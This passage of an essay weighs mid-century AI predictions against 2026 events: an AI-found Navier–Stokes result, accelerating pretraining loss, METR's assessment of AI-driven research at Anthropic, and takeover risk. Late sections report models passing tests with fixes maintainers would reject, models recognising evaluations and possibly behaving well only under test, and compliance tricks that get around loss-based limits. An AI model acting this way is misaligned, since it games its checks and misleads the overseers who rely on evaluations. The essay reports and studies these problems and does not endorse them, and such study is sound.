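The friends were right about the date, but Belle did not play the way Wiener had expected. He thought game-playing machines would resemble human experts, who rely on strategic judgement and study their opponents' habits. He even doubted that it was wise to assume an opponent always finds the best reply. Belle's search relied on that assumption throughout and examined about 160,000 positions a second. Wiener had also overrated the programs of 1960, which he said could play a respectable amateur game. Four years later, *Fortune*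 found the best of them little better than an advanced novice.

### Programming in ordinary language

Good's undated claim about language has held up better than the forecasts he put dates on. He agreed with the Cambridge linguist Margaret Masterman that near-perfect translation would require a deep analysis of meaning. He thought that programming a computer in ordinary typed language would depend on the same advance.

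Machine translation and programming in ordinary language did arrive close together. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Within a few years, transformers could write programs from typed requests. Machine translation is still unreliable for languages with little written material, so people could program in ordinary language somewhat before Good's condition was met.

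Good's reason was less accurate. Engineers trained the models on enormous amounts of text instead of giving them an analysis of meaning. But Good had allowed for something like this. He wrote that programming techniques might not be enough, and that people might need to build a partly random network and train it as they would a baby.

Good also described what machines would do if their intelligence had a ceiling. They would find information, translate, and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of this work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This fairly describes the language models of about 2023. The mathematical work that models did in 2026 suggests that any ceiling is higher than that.

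### Have machines surpassed their makers?

In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the AI found that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that the speed they give for the fluid becomes infinite. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents…* (2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that they needed 88 hours. Good had expected machines to work together better than human committees, whose members have to communicate through speech.

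The result is hard to reconcile with the Lovelace objection, because the people who built the agents had no proof to put into them. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that the announcement also caused controversy.

Ashby's account of intelligence as selection helps explain why machines did so well in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an agent can try many steps and keep the ones that work. In Ashby's terms, the proof is like a lock that clicks when one wheel is right. Few other problems let an agent check each step this way, so success in mathematics does not mean that machines can outdo people at everything.

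The proof also illustrates Wiener's warning that people may not understand what a machine has done until long after it has finished. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* that mathematicians were still unpacking the nearly incomprehensible argument two weeks after the announcement. The delay does little harm here, because the computer check shows that the proof is correct before anyone understands it. People have no such guarantee when an agent moves money or changes a company's software, and they may not be able to undo what it has done.

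### Are machines improving machines?

OpenAI has published figures showing that its models began to improve much faster in 2026. The figures measure pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to the fourth. The tester does the same for each word in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of every probability and averages the results. A word given a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the total, and one given 90 per cent adds only 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction.

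Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published these measurements for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, then calculated the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next word used to rise by about 2 per cent a year, and has since risen at a rate of about 17 per cent a year.

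The trend does not show what caused the improvement, which could plausibly have happened without any self-improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. One of OpenAI's leaders described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. People may therefore have done most of the work earlier, with the benefits all arriving at once.

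The measure has limits too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on. Loss also misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing to them, possibly as early as 2027.

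#### The study at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic, an AI company, and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

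Outsiders cannot check the main reasons for these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning:

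- A model's ability depends on the amount of computing used to train it and on how efficient the training methods are. AI helps mainly with the methods, so to double overall progress, the methods must improve two to three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying the work by some number speeds up discovery only by the square root of that number. Researchers would therefore have to become four to nine times as productive.
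- Researchers find the easy improvements first. To keep up the faster pace after several months, they may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust informal estimates.

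The amount of code written is a more objective measure. Anthropic said that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. That plainly doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because nobody would have bothered to write some of that code by hand. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher could do.

Two critics think METR gave AI too much credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. A company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone, but only twice as much if it also doubled its computing. When Tadepalli accounted for the added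 computing, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half.

The other critic, who writes under the name nostalgebraist, asked whether Anthropic had simply received the same benefit as OpenAI, but later. The question appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants were not yet good enough.

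Even on these critics' accounts, AI may be doing a substantial part of the work of building its successors. This is partial self-improvement, because people still choose the goals, pay for the computers and decide what to train. It goes well beyond Samuel's program, which could adjust a short list of weights but could not help anyone write a better checkers program.

The improvement may also come from a different source than Good expected. He imagined machines designing better machines. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the designs and collections of training text published from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, a machine might help its successor more by preparing its training text than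 by redesigning it, which would be closer to Turing's idea of a teacher than to Good's idea of an engineer.

### Is this an intelligence explosion?

An explosion requires the pace of improvement to keep rising, not just double once. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20. If they keep gaining 20, each year's improvement will be the same size as the last, which is the case of r = 1 in the calculation of Good's argument. It is not yet clear from the data whether r is above 1, because too little time has passed since the pace changed.

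Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers have doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the views of the most pessimistic economists, though a shortage could still come later. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

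Davidson also mentions that some new methods may help only when companies train much larger models, so progress could slow if companies could not keep increasing the computing they use for training. A smarter machine could not easily avoid this slowdown, because it would need the extra computing before it could test its ideas.

Self-improvement also depends on the test for "better" that Good called for in 1959. Machines have advanced quickly at tasks for which engineers have good tests, such as predicting text, proving theorems and making programs run faster, but engineers have no comparable test for whether a research project is worth a year's work.

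Progress has been uneven even within programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of ability and finds that progress on three of them sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, improved at a steady rate throughout. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these conditions.

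### Do machines do what people meant?

Wiener's warning about the gap between what people ask for and what they want has come true in ordinary software work. Programmers often test AI by having it fix real bugs in existing programs, and they count a fix as successful if the program then passes a set of automated tests. METR found that the people who maintain those programs would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The tests measured only part of what makes code acceptable to them.

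Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements, argued in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* that the same problem could end in disaster. Machines learn best what people can measure, and reducing the number of reported crimes, for example, is easier than preventing crime. He feared that people would gradually lose the ability to pursue what they really wanted. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions fits this fear, since a machine that learns to pursue high scores can mislead the people who award them without having a will of its own. OpenAI reported in 2026 on a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and METR investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

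Good never explained how people could tell a docile machine from one that only appeared docile, and this is now a practical problem. METR published experiments with 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the situation looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave well only during the test, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

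Wiener's rule that understanding must keep up with a machine's performance has also returned as a proposal. Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its loss figures. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and recursive self-improvement is the process Good described.

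But a limit on loss alone would have a flaw that Wiener would have recognised. It would require companies to stop improving one number, when people want to slow the development of dangerous abilities. A company could comply by leaving pretraining alone and putting more effort into reinforcement learning, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply.

### Has there been a takeover?

Machines have not taken control of human affairs. People still own the computers, choose which models to train and can shut them down. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR added that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

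A seizure of power would be easy to recognise, at least afterwards, but the slower takeover that Butler, Forster and Ashby described is harder to rule out, because there might be no particular day on which people became too dependent on machines to switch them off. Most predictions of this kind also gave no date. Turing wrote "at some stage", so no amount of waiting can disprove his prediction, but it should not count as fulfilled merely because machines are improving.

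### The problem of hindsight

The early writers can seem more far-sighted than they were because people remember the warnings that now seem apt. Many accounts of AI risk mention Wiener's warning about machines that follow instructions literally, but not his expectation that computers would be slow to master translation, or Good's hope that American and Russian machines would meet at a summit conference and join together.

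The table has the same bias, since it draws on a history of people who warned about intelligent machines or expected them soon. A fairer test would include the sceptics, some of whom did badly. Hall denied in 1891 that a machine could produce anything more complex than itself, and Samuel thought people's understanding would have to grow along with the machines. Others did better. In 1972 McCarthy called self-improving systems too primitive to be dangerous, and he was right for decades, while anyone who had prepared for Good's explosion in 1978 would have waited in vain.

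Some recent forecasters have instead underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Cotra now writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which would be by late 2027.
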